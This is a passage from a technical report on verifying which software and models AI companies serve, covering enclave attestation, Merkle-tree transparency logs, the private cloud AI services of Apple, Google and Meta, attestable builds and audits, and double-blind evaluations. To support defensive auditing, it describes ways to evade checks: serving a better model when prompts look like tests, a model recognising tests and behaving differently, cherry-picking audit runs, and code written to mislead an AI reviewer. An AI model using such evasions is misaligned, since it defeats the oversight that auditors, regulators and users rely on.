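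They also help prevent relays, in which an attacker diverts a customer to another machine running the same program. Attestation alone may allow this because it identifies software but not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying attestation to a connection, and that none prevented such relays. *TEE Anchor* argues that a well-built tie fails only if a private key leaks, which under its assumptions takes a physical attack, so knowing that the machine is in a guarded building removes that risk.

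Most of these schemes, however, do not protect an audit from the machine's owner. An AI company could sign for its own machines, and the verifier would learn that the report came from the company's own building, where the company is free to tamper with them. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own hardware. Proof of Cloud comes closer to what an auditor needs, because members can witness a machine in person and no single member can add one to the list.

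The auditor could insist that a neutral host keep the servers, but large enough neutral hosts are hard to find, since the largest cloud companies build AI models themselves or own stakes in companies that do. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list technicians, suppliers and governments among those who might get a few minutes with a server in a guarded building.

### Seals, cameras and tamper-resistant boxes

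If the company has to keep its own machines, inspectors can try to make tampering visible. They could seal the servers, point cameras at them and compare the seals with earlier photographs on each visit. Ruiloba Portilla's review of verification methods includes such cameras, but warns that any tampering with the cameras must also be detectable, that someone must check them on site, and that a sophisticated attacker may still get around them.

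The DDRop device takes minutes to install, so a camera failure lasting an afternoon leaves more than enough time to install one. Data centre staff also regularly open servers to replace broken parts, which breaks the seals. Unless an inspector attends every repair, the company gets routine opportunities to tamper. Seals also can't show whether hardware was tampered with before they were applied. To cover that period, Ruiloba Portilla describes following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but tracking millions of devices would be a large task, and the method is hard to apply to chips already in use.

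A stronger version is an enclosure that resists tampering or disables the machine when someone opens it. Ruiloba Portilla says that major technical problems remain for whole servers, and that whoever controls such a mechanism could abuse it. Manufacturers can build tamper resistance into smaller products. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips in November 2026. This shows that AMD considers physical attackers worth designing against when customers ask, although these chips are not the server processors that run SEV-SNP.

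### Revocation

When a key leaks, the maker can put its certificate on a revocation list, and verifiers who check the list will reject reports signed with that key. *TEE Anchor* points out that this can be slow, because someone has to report the leak to the maker first. Its scheme lets the organisation that vouched for a machine withdraw its endorsement immediately.

Revocation works only if somebody learns of the leak and reports it. Chuang and colleagues published their attack, but a company that extracts a key from its own server to deceive an auditor will keep quiet. If the company also endorses its own machines, withdrawing the endorsement would be up to the company itself. When the weakness is in the design, the maker would have to revoke a whole generation of processors and cut off every honest customer who uses them.

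Revoking a leaked key also doesn't show which earlier reports were genuine. If an auditor learns that a key leaked at some unknown date, every report signed with that key is in doubt, including those that regulators have already acted on.

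## Public logs, and AI services that outsiders can check

Even if no key leaks and nobody opens a server, an AI company can cheat by running different software for one customer. Suppose a government orders a company to spy on a journalist. The company builds a special version of its serving code that copies prompts, and sends only the journalist's requests to it. Rebuilders find nothing wrong, because they check the version the company publishes. The hardware correctly reports the special version's measurement, but if the journalist's app gets its reference value from the company, the company can send that app a matching value.

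Spot checks rarely catch this. If the company targets one of its ten million users and outsiders test 1,000 users at random, they have a 0.01% chance of picking the victim. A company can also give the evaluated model to accounts it knows belong to auditors, and a cheaper model to everyone else.

A transparency log, a public record that its operator can add to but not secretly alter, makes both versions of the trick much riskier. The customer's device sends data to a server only if the server's measurement is in the log. The company then has to list the special version publicly or give up on the victim's data. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, although it stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build.

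### Proving that an entry is in the log

A phone can't download a whole log every time it connects to a server. A Merkle tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, lets the operator prove that an entry is present by sending only a few hashes. For a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. H stands for the hash function.

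| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | R = H(h1234, h5678) |

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends h4, h12 and h5678. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. The phone hashes entry 3 itself to get h3, then computes:

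h34 = H(h3, h4)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

R = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the tree. To fake a proof for a missing entry, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can do in practice.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

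The phone also needs to know that the operator has not rewritten old entries. Suppose it saw the log when there were six entries, and the root was H(h1234, h56). Now there are eight. The operator sends a consistency proof made up of h1234, h56 and h78, and the phone checks two things:

H(h1234, h56) = the old root

H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) = the new root

If both hold, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had changed entry 2, h1234 would be different, and no set of hashes could satisfy both equations.

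### Checking the log operator

These proofs don't stop an operator from showing different logs to different people, which is called a split view. The journalist might see a log in which entry 9 is the special version, while everyone else sees one in which entry 9 is something harmless. Both logs would have valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. The journalist sees only one root, but anyone who saw both could prove the fraud, because the operator would have signed two different roots for a log of nine entries.

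Independent witnesses can prevent this. Each witness stores the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. The phone rejects any root that lacks enough countersignatures.

How many dishonest witnesses a split view takes depends on how many countersignatures the phone requires. Suppose there are n witnesses and the phone requires q of them. The operator needs q signatures on each of two conflicting roots, or 2q in total. An honest witness signs at most one of the roots, and a dishonest one may sign both. If f witnesses are dishonest, the operator can collect at most n + f signatures, so the attack works only if

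f ≥ 2q − n.

With five witnesses and three required signatures, a dishonest log needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting roots signed. If four signatures are required, it needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log can't issue a usable root whenever two witnesses are offline.

A witness has little work to do because it handles only roots and short proofs. It doesn't read the entries, so someone else has to look for harmful ones.

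### What happened with web certificates

The largest test of this idea is on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the server presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to that site. Browsers trust dozens of authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran.

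Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates that lack evidence of logging. This evidence usually consists of signed promises from two or more logs to add the certificate, normally within a day. Such promises are weaker evidence than an inclusion proof.

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during an internal test. Symantec said it had issued 23 such test certificates, but Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec then admitted to another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. After outsiders found further problems in 2017, Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's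 certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

The logs worked here because Google knew which certificates it had ordered, so it could easily recognise a false one, and because, as the maker of Chrome, it could punish the authority that issued it.

Logging achieves little unless the right people check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare operates certificate logs itself and offers its customers alerts about new certificates, but it learned of the Fina certificates only in September 2025, when other people pointed them out.

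### Sigstore and software

Sigstore is a free public service that does the same for software. A developer, or an automated build service, proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. The developer or build service then signs the new program, and the signature goes into a public log called Rekor. Developers no longer have to guard a signing key for years, and anyone can look up what was signed in their name.

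Tinfoil, a small company that runs AI models in enclaves, uses Sigstore to supply reference values. According to Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025), the code-hosting company GitHub builds Tinfoil's public source code and signs a log entry listing the source version, the build tools and the expected measurement. The customer's software fetches this entry, compares it with the enclave's report and refuses to connect if they differ.

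Tinfoil acknowledges that customers still have to trust the chip makers, GitHub, Sigstore and the compiler. It was working on reproducible builds so that customers would not have to trust GitHub for the build result. Customers also have to trust the software that makes the comparison, so Tinfoil publishes the source code for them to compile their own copy.

A correct log entry can still describe a harmful program. In December 2024 attackers tampered with the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. The first two malicious releases had valid Sigstore records because the project's usual build process on GitHub had produced them. Those records helped investigators work out how the attackers had got in. The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload two more releases directly, and these had no records. A user who insisted on a record would have avoided only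 the later two releases.

### Three services from large companies

Apple, Google and Meta each run a cloud AI service that combines public records with enclaves or similar hardware. They built these services to keep users' data secret, even from their own staff. This requires a user's phone to check what software a server runs before sending it private data, so the same machinery can help show which model a company is serving.

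Apple describes its design in the 2024 post *Private Cloud Compute*, Google in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), and Meta in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026).

| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Measurements of all code on the servers | Hashes of the servers' application programs | Hashes of programs, models, system prompts and approved machines |
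| Who keeps it | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production program, and some source code | An open source connection library, and the rest only with Google's permission | Programs, if Meta accepts them as eligible researchers |
| What the phone checks | That the server's measurement matches a logged release | That the server holds a key that Google issues after an internal check | The chip's signed report, its link to the connection, and Cloudflare's signatures |
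| What only the company sees | Most of the source code | Most of the software and the design of its AI chips | Models, system prompts and much of the source code |

### Apple

An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it. Apple also makes it hard to target a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and Apple's system assigns servers without identifying the user. To spy on one journalist, Apple would have to publish the altered server software in the log, and the journalist's requests would have to reach a server running it by chance.

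Outsiders may have to wait to see what a logged version does. Apple commits to publishing each program within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it has released the related software updates. So a harmful version could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple had a copy.

Outsiders do examine the software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher outside Apple used the company's published test environment to find a serious flaw in the servers' start-up software. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The iPhone's check could not have revealed this flaw, because the faulty code was genuinely Apple's.

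Apple's design leaves almost every trust root with Apple. Apple designed the original servers' chips, certifies each server, runs the log and writes the iPhone software that does the checking. Its design post names no independent witnesses for the log. An outside observer watches Apple's staff inspect new servers before they enter service, and Apple commissions an outside audit of this process every quarter. The auditor expresses no opinion on the AI services themselves.

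In June 2026 Apple began moving some of this work to Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists the hardware as Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple would need Google's help to tamper with those machines, but users now also have to trust hardware from three more companies.

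### Google

Google's own systems check each server against internal reference values and then give it a secret key. A phone using Google's service accepts any server that can use this key. It never compares the server's measurement with a public record, so the published hashes don't affect whether the phone sends its data.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found that the system protects well against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could still expose users' data, for example by having its central authorisation system approve a doctored server. The reviewers call this unavoidable because somebody has to build the hardware that processes the data, and computing on encrypted data is far too slow for AI.

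That is a good argument for having to trust the chip maker, but it doesn't explain why the phone has to rely on Google's internal check of the software, since Apple's and Meta's phone software compares measurements with a log.

The reviewers also had trouble verifying Google's log. Only Google and auditors it let into its internal systems could tell whether anyone had compromised the service. Google's instructions for auditors didn't explain how to validate the keys that sign approved software, so the check would have passed with an attacker's key. The worked example also skipped confirming that entries were in Rekor. Anderson and colleagues stress that they did not review the log's cryptography exhaustively.

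In one test, the reviewers wanted to confirm that a crashing server would not save users' data. They did not have permission to check this themselves, so Google's staff crashed the programs while the reviewers watched on a shared screen.

In November 2025, Google said that future versions would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that it covered only approved programs.

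### WhatsApp

WhatsApp's AI service summarises messages and suggests replies. Of the three companies, Meta describes the most thorough check performed on the phone. The app contains AMD's root key, the minimum chip firmware version it will accept and Cloudflare's public key. It verifies the chip's report, confirms that the report belongs to this connection, and requires a valid signature from Cloudflare for each program. These signatures expire, and Meta issues a new list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

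Much of this came out of two outside reviews before the launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, found 28 problems, eight of them serious. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones. Several would have let someone get around the log:

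- The app didn't check which of Meta's logs a signature came from. An engineer could have listed a malicious version in a test log that nobody monitored, and phones would have accepted it. Meta fixed this.
- The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider could have used them to run malicious code while the report still looked correct. Meta fixed this too.
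- The hash of a private folder, such as one holding a model's weights, covered the files' contents but not their names. An engineer could have shown reviewers a file labelled as unused, then renamed it so that the server loaded it as the model, without changing the hash. The report's summary lists this problem as resolved, but its detailed entry says that it is not.

CyberInsider reports that NCC Group reviewed the same service and found that phones received certain encryption keys directly from Meta. Meta could have sent false keys to chosen users, allowing the kind of targeting that the log is meant to prevent. Meta fixed the problem, and the app now gets these keys through another company.

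The log is still weak because Cloudflare signs a numbered series of entries without linking each entry to the next. Hess and colleagues warned that if Cloudflare and Meta worked together, they could show two people different histories, even of events that both companies had recorded honestly. They suggested including the previous hash in each new one, or switching to a Merkle tree. Meta replied that an attack would need two separate companies, and promised improvements in future versions. In October 2026, Meta still described the log as simple and without a Merkle tree.

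WhatsApp and Cloudflare already use a better design for a separate log, which records WhatsApp users' encryption keys. That log is a tree of hashes, and Cloudflare audits it.

Meta's log does contain one thing the running claim needs, a hash of the model that outsiders could compare with an evaluator's. Meta would first have to include the file names when computing the hash, because otherwise two different arrangements of the files could produce the same one.

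### Does anyone rebuild, watch and compare?

Outsiders cannot fully rebuild any of these three services from source. Apple publishes only part of its source code, and Google lets only approved auditors trace its programs back to their source code. Hess and colleagues considered it infeasible for outsiders to find malicious code in Meta's programs without more of the source, because changing a single instruction could create a back door. They also found that one Meta engineer could have made such a change without colleagues noticing. Meta has since automated its builds, but in April 2026 Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge.

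These logs are also harder to monitor than certificate logs. Google could spot Symantec's false certificate because it knew which certificates it had requested. Only the company running an AI service knows which releases it intended, so it can use the log to catch a rogue engineer. An outsider sees only another hash and has to analyze the program to learn whether it is harmful.

Researchers also have little time to inspect the software on WhatsApp's servers. Meta releases a new base system for them every week, and each version expires within weeks. But Meta may withhold some programs from researchers for up to 90 days while suppliers fix security flaws, so a version could expire before any researcher receives it. Hess and colleagues therefore judged the system by "eventual transparency", a standard that allows malicious code to run as long as somebody is likely to find it later. To make detection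 likely, they called for public tools that automatically collect, verify and archive everything in the log.

Users could help expose a split view by comparing what their phones have seen. WhatsApp can produce a report containing the server's attestation and Cloudflare's signature, but this feature is off by default. Because the log's entries aren't linked, two people would also have to compare them one by one. Without these comparisons, users have to trust the two companies not to collude. heise online's *Writing Help* says that both reviews of the service reached much the same conclusion, and that users must also trust that the unpublished parts contain no back door.

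When a phone finds a mismatch, it refuses to send the request. This protects the user's data, but the user may notice only that a feature has stopped working, and nobody else learns of the mismatch unless the phone reports it to someone other than the company.

If a harmful version got into the log, the company could not easily deny having approved it. Researchers could publish what they found, and customers or regulators could respond. But nobody has the power over these companies that Google had over Symantec, because the company that runs the service also writes the software that checks it.

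## Checking code and models that must stay secret

A phone can find a secret program's hash in a log, but the hash doesn't reveal what the program does. The company could reveal that by publishing the program, but most AI companies refuse to publish the weights of their best models or the code that serves them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) estimates that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and notes growing concern that stolen weights would threaten national security.

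Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test loses its value once a model has trained on them. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's ordinary service gives the company a readable copy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A company that promises not to keep the questions may still leak them into its training data by accident. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep test questions secret.

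An enclave can hold both sides' secrets, run an agreed program on them and release only the result, with a signed report of which program it ran. It serves much the same purpose as a zero-knowledge proof but relies on hardware instead of mathematics.

### Compiling inside an enclave

Outsiders can't rebuild a program if they don't have its source. Even with the source, some builds never give the same file twice, such as phone firmware that contains a digital signature made with a fresh random number. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose having an enclave compile the source once and sign a statement of what went in and what came out. It works like this:

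1. A fresh enclave starts from a public machine image, so outsiders know what measurement to expect.
2. A small recording program inside the enclave opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for untrusted code.
3. The sandbox fetches the source code and build instructions, and the recorder stores their hash.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the finished program's hash.
5. The chip signs a report containing the image's measurement, the source hash and the program hash. The report goes into a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down.

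The recorder has to store the source hash before the build begins, because the build runs scripts that an attacker may have written. The recorder accepts only one source hash per build, so a malicious script can't replace it later with the hash of harmless source. The script can report a false hash for the finished program, but then the copy that users download won't match that hash.

Hugenroth and colleagues argue that this would have exposed the SolarWinds intruders, because a modified build image has a different measurement. The xz attacker would have had to put the altered build script in the public repository, where reviewers could have seen it.

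The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. It built the Linux kernel, the large compiler Clang, and five Debian packages that still did not build reproducibly, all without changes to their source code. The enclave took about 42 seconds to start. Building the whole test set then took 1 hour 34 minutes instead of 1 hour 22 minutes. With a stricter sandbox, it took 2 hours 14 minutes.

Someone who rebuilds a program trusts their own computer, while someone who accepts an attestable build trusts a chip maker. If the build is also reproducible, enclaves on chips from several makers can each run it and compare results. A false match then requires a failure in every maker's chips. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores removing the need to trust a chip maker by compiling inside a system that produces a mathematical proof that it ran the compiler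 correctly.

### Making the builder itself reproducible

A verifier who reads the enclave's report needs to know a genuine builder's measurement. Kettle, Confidential.ai's build system, solves this with a machine image that outsiders can rebuild.

Kettle's developers compile each release with StageX, a set of compilers and tools that people can build entirely from source and that gives the same output every time. They then assemble the machine image from the Kettle program and a published recipe. Anyone can repeat both steps and compute the launch measurement, which covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and start-up options, and Kettle itself. Measuring the start-up options matters because the host could otherwise use them to switch off a security feature without changing any file.

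Only the builder has to be reproducible. The programs it compiles can contain dates, random numbers or signatures that differ between builds, so making one builder reproducible makes many ordinary builds checkable.

For each build, Kettle writes a document listing the source version, every library, the tools and the hash of each finished file. The chip's signed report includes the document's hash. A user checks the report, then the document against the report, then the downloaded program against the document, without rebuilding anything. Kettle also arranges the input hashes in a Merkle tree, so a company can prove that it used a particular version of a library without revealing the others.

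A company with secret source code can check Kettle's attestation and then send the code over an encrypted connection tied to that attestation, so the host never sees the code. The company also supplies a random number that the host has to set when it launches the enclave. If the signed report contains that number, the company can tell that the host started this enclave for it.

Kettle doesn't yet have the inner sandbox that Hugenroth and colleagues use, though Arko and Asad list it as future work. Going without it may be acceptable for a company that wants an accurate record of its own builds. In an audit, the company under suspicion writes the build scripts and would gain from altering the record, so the recorder needs protection from the build.

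### Adding an audit

A build certificate shows that a secret program was built from particular secret source code, but that alone is little help to a customer who can read neither. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura adds a second enclave that examines the same source code and signs its findings. This enclave could scan the code for known mistakes, test the program with random inputs, trace where private data goes, have an AI model review the code or check a formal proof.

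The method produces two certificates, each signed by a chip:

| | Build certificate | Audit certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the enclave received | Hash of the source code, hash of the build configuration | The same two hashes, plus the hash of any private extras such as a formal proof |
| What it did | Compiled the code | Ran audits with publicly stated settings |
| What came out | The program's measurement | The verdicts |

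The outsider sees hashes, audit settings and verdicts, but no code. Both certificates include the build configuration because the same source code can produce different programs. For example, a single setting might turn on a debugging feature that saves every prompt.

Suppose a company keeps its serving program secret, and customers want to know that the program never writes their prompts to disk. The company's source code has the hash 7c1e, and its build configuration has the hash 40d2 (real hashes are much longer). The builder compiles them into a program with the measurement b93a. The auditor traces prompts through source 7c1e under configuration 40d2 and finds no path to the disk.

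The company starts the program and sends both certificates to the verifier, who makes four checks:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce and receives a signed report saying that it is running b93a.
2. The verifier rebuilds the builder from public source and gets the measurement 5f08. The build certificate must come from an enclave with that measurement.
3. The verifier does the same for the auditor and gets e6a7. The audit certificate must come from an enclave with that measurement.
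4. The source and configuration hashes must be the same in both certificates, and the program in the build certificate must be the one on the server.

Now suppose the company cheats.

| Attempt | Server runs | Build certificate | Audit certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | b93a | 7c1e and 40d2 give b93a | 7c1e and 40d2 pass | Accepted |
| Swap the program after the audit | d415 | 7c1e and 40d2 give b93a | 7c1e and 40d2 pass | Rejected: d415 is not b93a |
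| Show an audit of other code | d415 | 2f60 and 40d2 give d415 | 7c1e and 40d2 pass | Rejected: 2f60 is not 7c1e |
| Change a build setting | 88c3 | 7c1e and 91ab give 88c3 | 7c1e and 40d2 pass | Rejected: 91ab is not 40d2 |
| Use a doctored auditor, 0b77 | d415 | 2f60 and 40d2 give d415 | 2f60 and 40d2 pass | Rejected: 0b77 is not e6a7 |

The certificates need no nonce, because they record finished jobs and the company can reuse them for every server that runs the program. But they become useless if the chip maker revokes the firmware version they came from. The company then has to repeat the audit and the build. If the build isn't reproducible, the new program will have a different measurement, and the company will have to replace the old program on its servers.

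Imamura also warns about libraries that a program loads only when it runs. Someone can replace such a library without changing the program's hash, so the server's own attestation has to cover the libraries too.

So far Imamura has demonstrated only one part of the chain. In the test, an Intel SGX enclave checked a Python script with Bandit, a free security scanner, and produced a signed report containing the script's hash and the findings. The test did not include a build certificate or a server to compare it with.

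### Why the builder and auditor must be public

In the last row of the table, the company used an auditor that approves everything. The auditor's certificate had a valid signature from a genuine chip, and the verifier could reject it only because it had the real auditor's measurement to compare it with. If the real auditor were secret, the verifier would again be matching the hash of a program it could not inspect. Imamura therefore requires both the builder and the auditor to be open source and reproducible, or at least available as finished programs that anyone can hash and study.

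Making the builder and auditor public helps only if people inspect them. A trap in the builder's compilers or the auditor's analysis tools could produce false certificates with the expected measurement. This is Thompson's attack again, but outsiders can concentrate on one public builder and one public auditor instead of every company's secret code. They can check the tools with diverse double-compiling or by building them from a small seed.

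A company that hosts these programs could also forge both certificates with a stolen signing key. Imamura recommends a neutral host and suggests cloud companies, but the largest cloud companies are hardly neutral in an audit of an AI company.

### Testing a secret model on secret questions

An evaluation can keep both the model and the questions secret. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

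These organisations took part:

- Google DeepMind supplied the model, and Google's cloud hosted the enclave.
- MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, supplied questions from AILuminate, its safety benchmark. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.
- AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran the test.
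- OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program that coordinated the two sides.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

The enclave combined an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. In the general procedure, each side checks the enclave's attestation and then sends its secrets over an encrypted connection. PySyft runs code only after both sides approve it. In the AILuminate test, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. The system was meant to keep the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI.

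Approving code is difficult when the code is also secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. Everyone can inspect those functions, and none of them can send data out of the enclave. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. AVERI could then be confident that Google's hidden code could not leak the questions, without seeing how the model works.

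The pilot fell short of this in three ways:

- Google's code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or limit all of it to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system. Its source is open, but each build uses Google's private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

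AVERI's questions therefore depended on Google's honesty more than the term "double-blind" implies. An independently hosted attestable build could fix the second problem, because it can link the source to the result while keeping signing keys secret. AVERI could fix the third by verifying the chips' reports itself.

Trask and colleagues state that the system runs with less than 5% overhead, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. Some independent tests of the H100 found higher overhead, though even that matters little for a test that runs once. For the parties, the main work was drawing up legal agreements and reviewing each other's code.

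The paper shows that such an evaluation is possible but gives no test scores. In an earlier, much smaller trial in 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial also used an H100 enclave, but neither side had a real secret to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that both the model and the data were already public.

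### From the evaluated weights to the served weights

The Gemini pilot does not establish that the evaluated model is the one Google now serves. Google chose which weights to load, and the paper describes no published hash that customers could check against the model they are using.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, had already designed a system that covers this step. (The name is almost the same as Imamura's, but this system tests models instead of code.) Suppose the model's weights have the hash 3ad9 and the secret test has the hash 61f0:

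1. The company and the evaluator each encrypt their files and send them to an enclave. The enclave hashes both, runs the test and signs a certificate: weights 3ad9 scored 92 on test 61f0. The certificate goes into a public log.
2. The company starts another enclave to serve customers. Its public code fetches the certificate from the log, hashes the weights that the company loads, and stops if the hash is not 3ad9.
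3. The customer's software checks the serving enclave's attestation and certificate before it sends a prompt.
4. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, its score, the prompt and the reply. If the reply is harmful, the customer can show a regulator exactly which evaluated model produced it.

If the company loads a cheaper model with the hash 9e52, the enclave will not run it. If the company removes this check from the code, the enclave's measurement changes and the customer's software will not connect.

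The hash has to cover more than the weights, because a company could serve the tested weights with a new system prompt or without the safety filter. The evaluator should therefore test and hash everything that affects the answers as one bundle.

Secret serving code can also go into the bundle. If both enclaves run the same bundle, and a sandbox stops it from contacting another model, customers know that the same code is answering them even though they can't read it. But the code could still behave differently during the test. For example, the bundle might contain two models and use the better one whenever a prompt looks like a test question. To rule this out, someone has to read the code or audit it for this trick. Imamura avoids the problem in a similar example by assuming that the serving code is open source and only the weights are secret.

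The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama 3.1 model in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper reports a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for a processor without an enclave. Enclaves with GPUs remove most of this penalty.

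Because the enclave had limited memory, they also had to use a compressed version of the model. Their design lets a company test a compressed version and serve the full one, with another certificate showing that the compressed version was made from the full one. This weakens the claim, because the two can behave differently. In their experiment, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, although the full model also had room for longer inputs. A customer should accept the test certificate only for the version that was tested.

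Repeating the evaluation on chips from several makers would protect the result against one bad maker, but Schnabl and colleagues note that it also puts the secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one of the enclaves would be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

### Recording how a model was trained

An enclave or security chip can also record a training run, which helps because outsiders can't yet repeat a large run and get the same weights. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an early attempt called AICert, by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. In AICert, a TPM records the computer's software at start-up and links the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished weights. Someone who has the data can hash it and check that the result matches the hash in the record.

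AICert covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on data publicly available online. Nobody outside the project had audited it. A TPM does not protect memory, so an operator could tamper with the training program while it ran, and the recorded hashes would stay the same. Enclaves with GPUs make this harder, and the project planned to use them next.

Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use the record to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no back doors, but they concede that the project does not detect poisoned data. The record shows which data the company used, but someone still has to examine that data. If the original model had a back door, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning won't reveal it.

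### Showing only the good results

A company can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Suppose an unsafe model passes a somewhat random test one time in 20. If the company runs the test 27 times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, and the certificate for that pass would be genuine even though the model is unsafe. Companies have already been selective in public rankings. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one AI lab tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and published the best score.

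Imamura acknowledges this problem and advises relying parties to state in advance which audits they require and with what settings. A company then can't choose an easy audit, but it could still run a hard one repeatedly and publish only the result it prefers. To prevent this, the auditor program could be set to start only after a public log contains an entry announcing the run. If the company then hid the result, the announcement would have no matching result, and customers could treat that as a failure.

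Because the auditor and its settings are public, the company's developers can also run it in private and change the code until it passes. This is useful if they fix real faults, but a dishonest developer can use the same method to find out what the auditor misses. A secret set of test questions is much harder to practise on.

### What a verdict is worth

A hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal how it behaves, and an audit certificate adds only what the audit established. If the auditor checked a formal proof, the verdict may cover every possible input, as long as the proof's assumptions hold and it proves the right property. An hour of testing on random inputs shows only that nothing went wrong on the inputs tried.

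A signed verdict is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Scanners like Bandit look for known risky patterns, so a program that sends every prompt to the company through an ordinary network connection could pass. An AI reviewer might notice this, but the developer can see the reviewer's instructions and write code to mislead it. Test scores have a similar weakness, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Imamura lets the relying party decide how much to trust each verdict.

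Keeping a test secret means that customers must again trust whoever chose it. A customer who reads that weights 3ad9 scored 92 on test 61f0 can't tell from the hash whether the test contains a thousand difficult questions or ten trivial ones. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a regulator agrees on the test with the evaluator beforehand, so at least one other party has read the questions. Customers still have to trust the regulator and the evaluator to have chosen a good test, and neither can prove this to them without revealing the questions.

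## Recomputation and proofs that need no trusted machine

A report from an enclave is good evidence only if the chip maker is honest and nobody has tampered with the machine. A verifier with its own computers can instead repeat some of the company's work and compare the results. If the model is secret or the work is too large to repeat, the company may be able to supply a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly.

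### Rerunning a random sample

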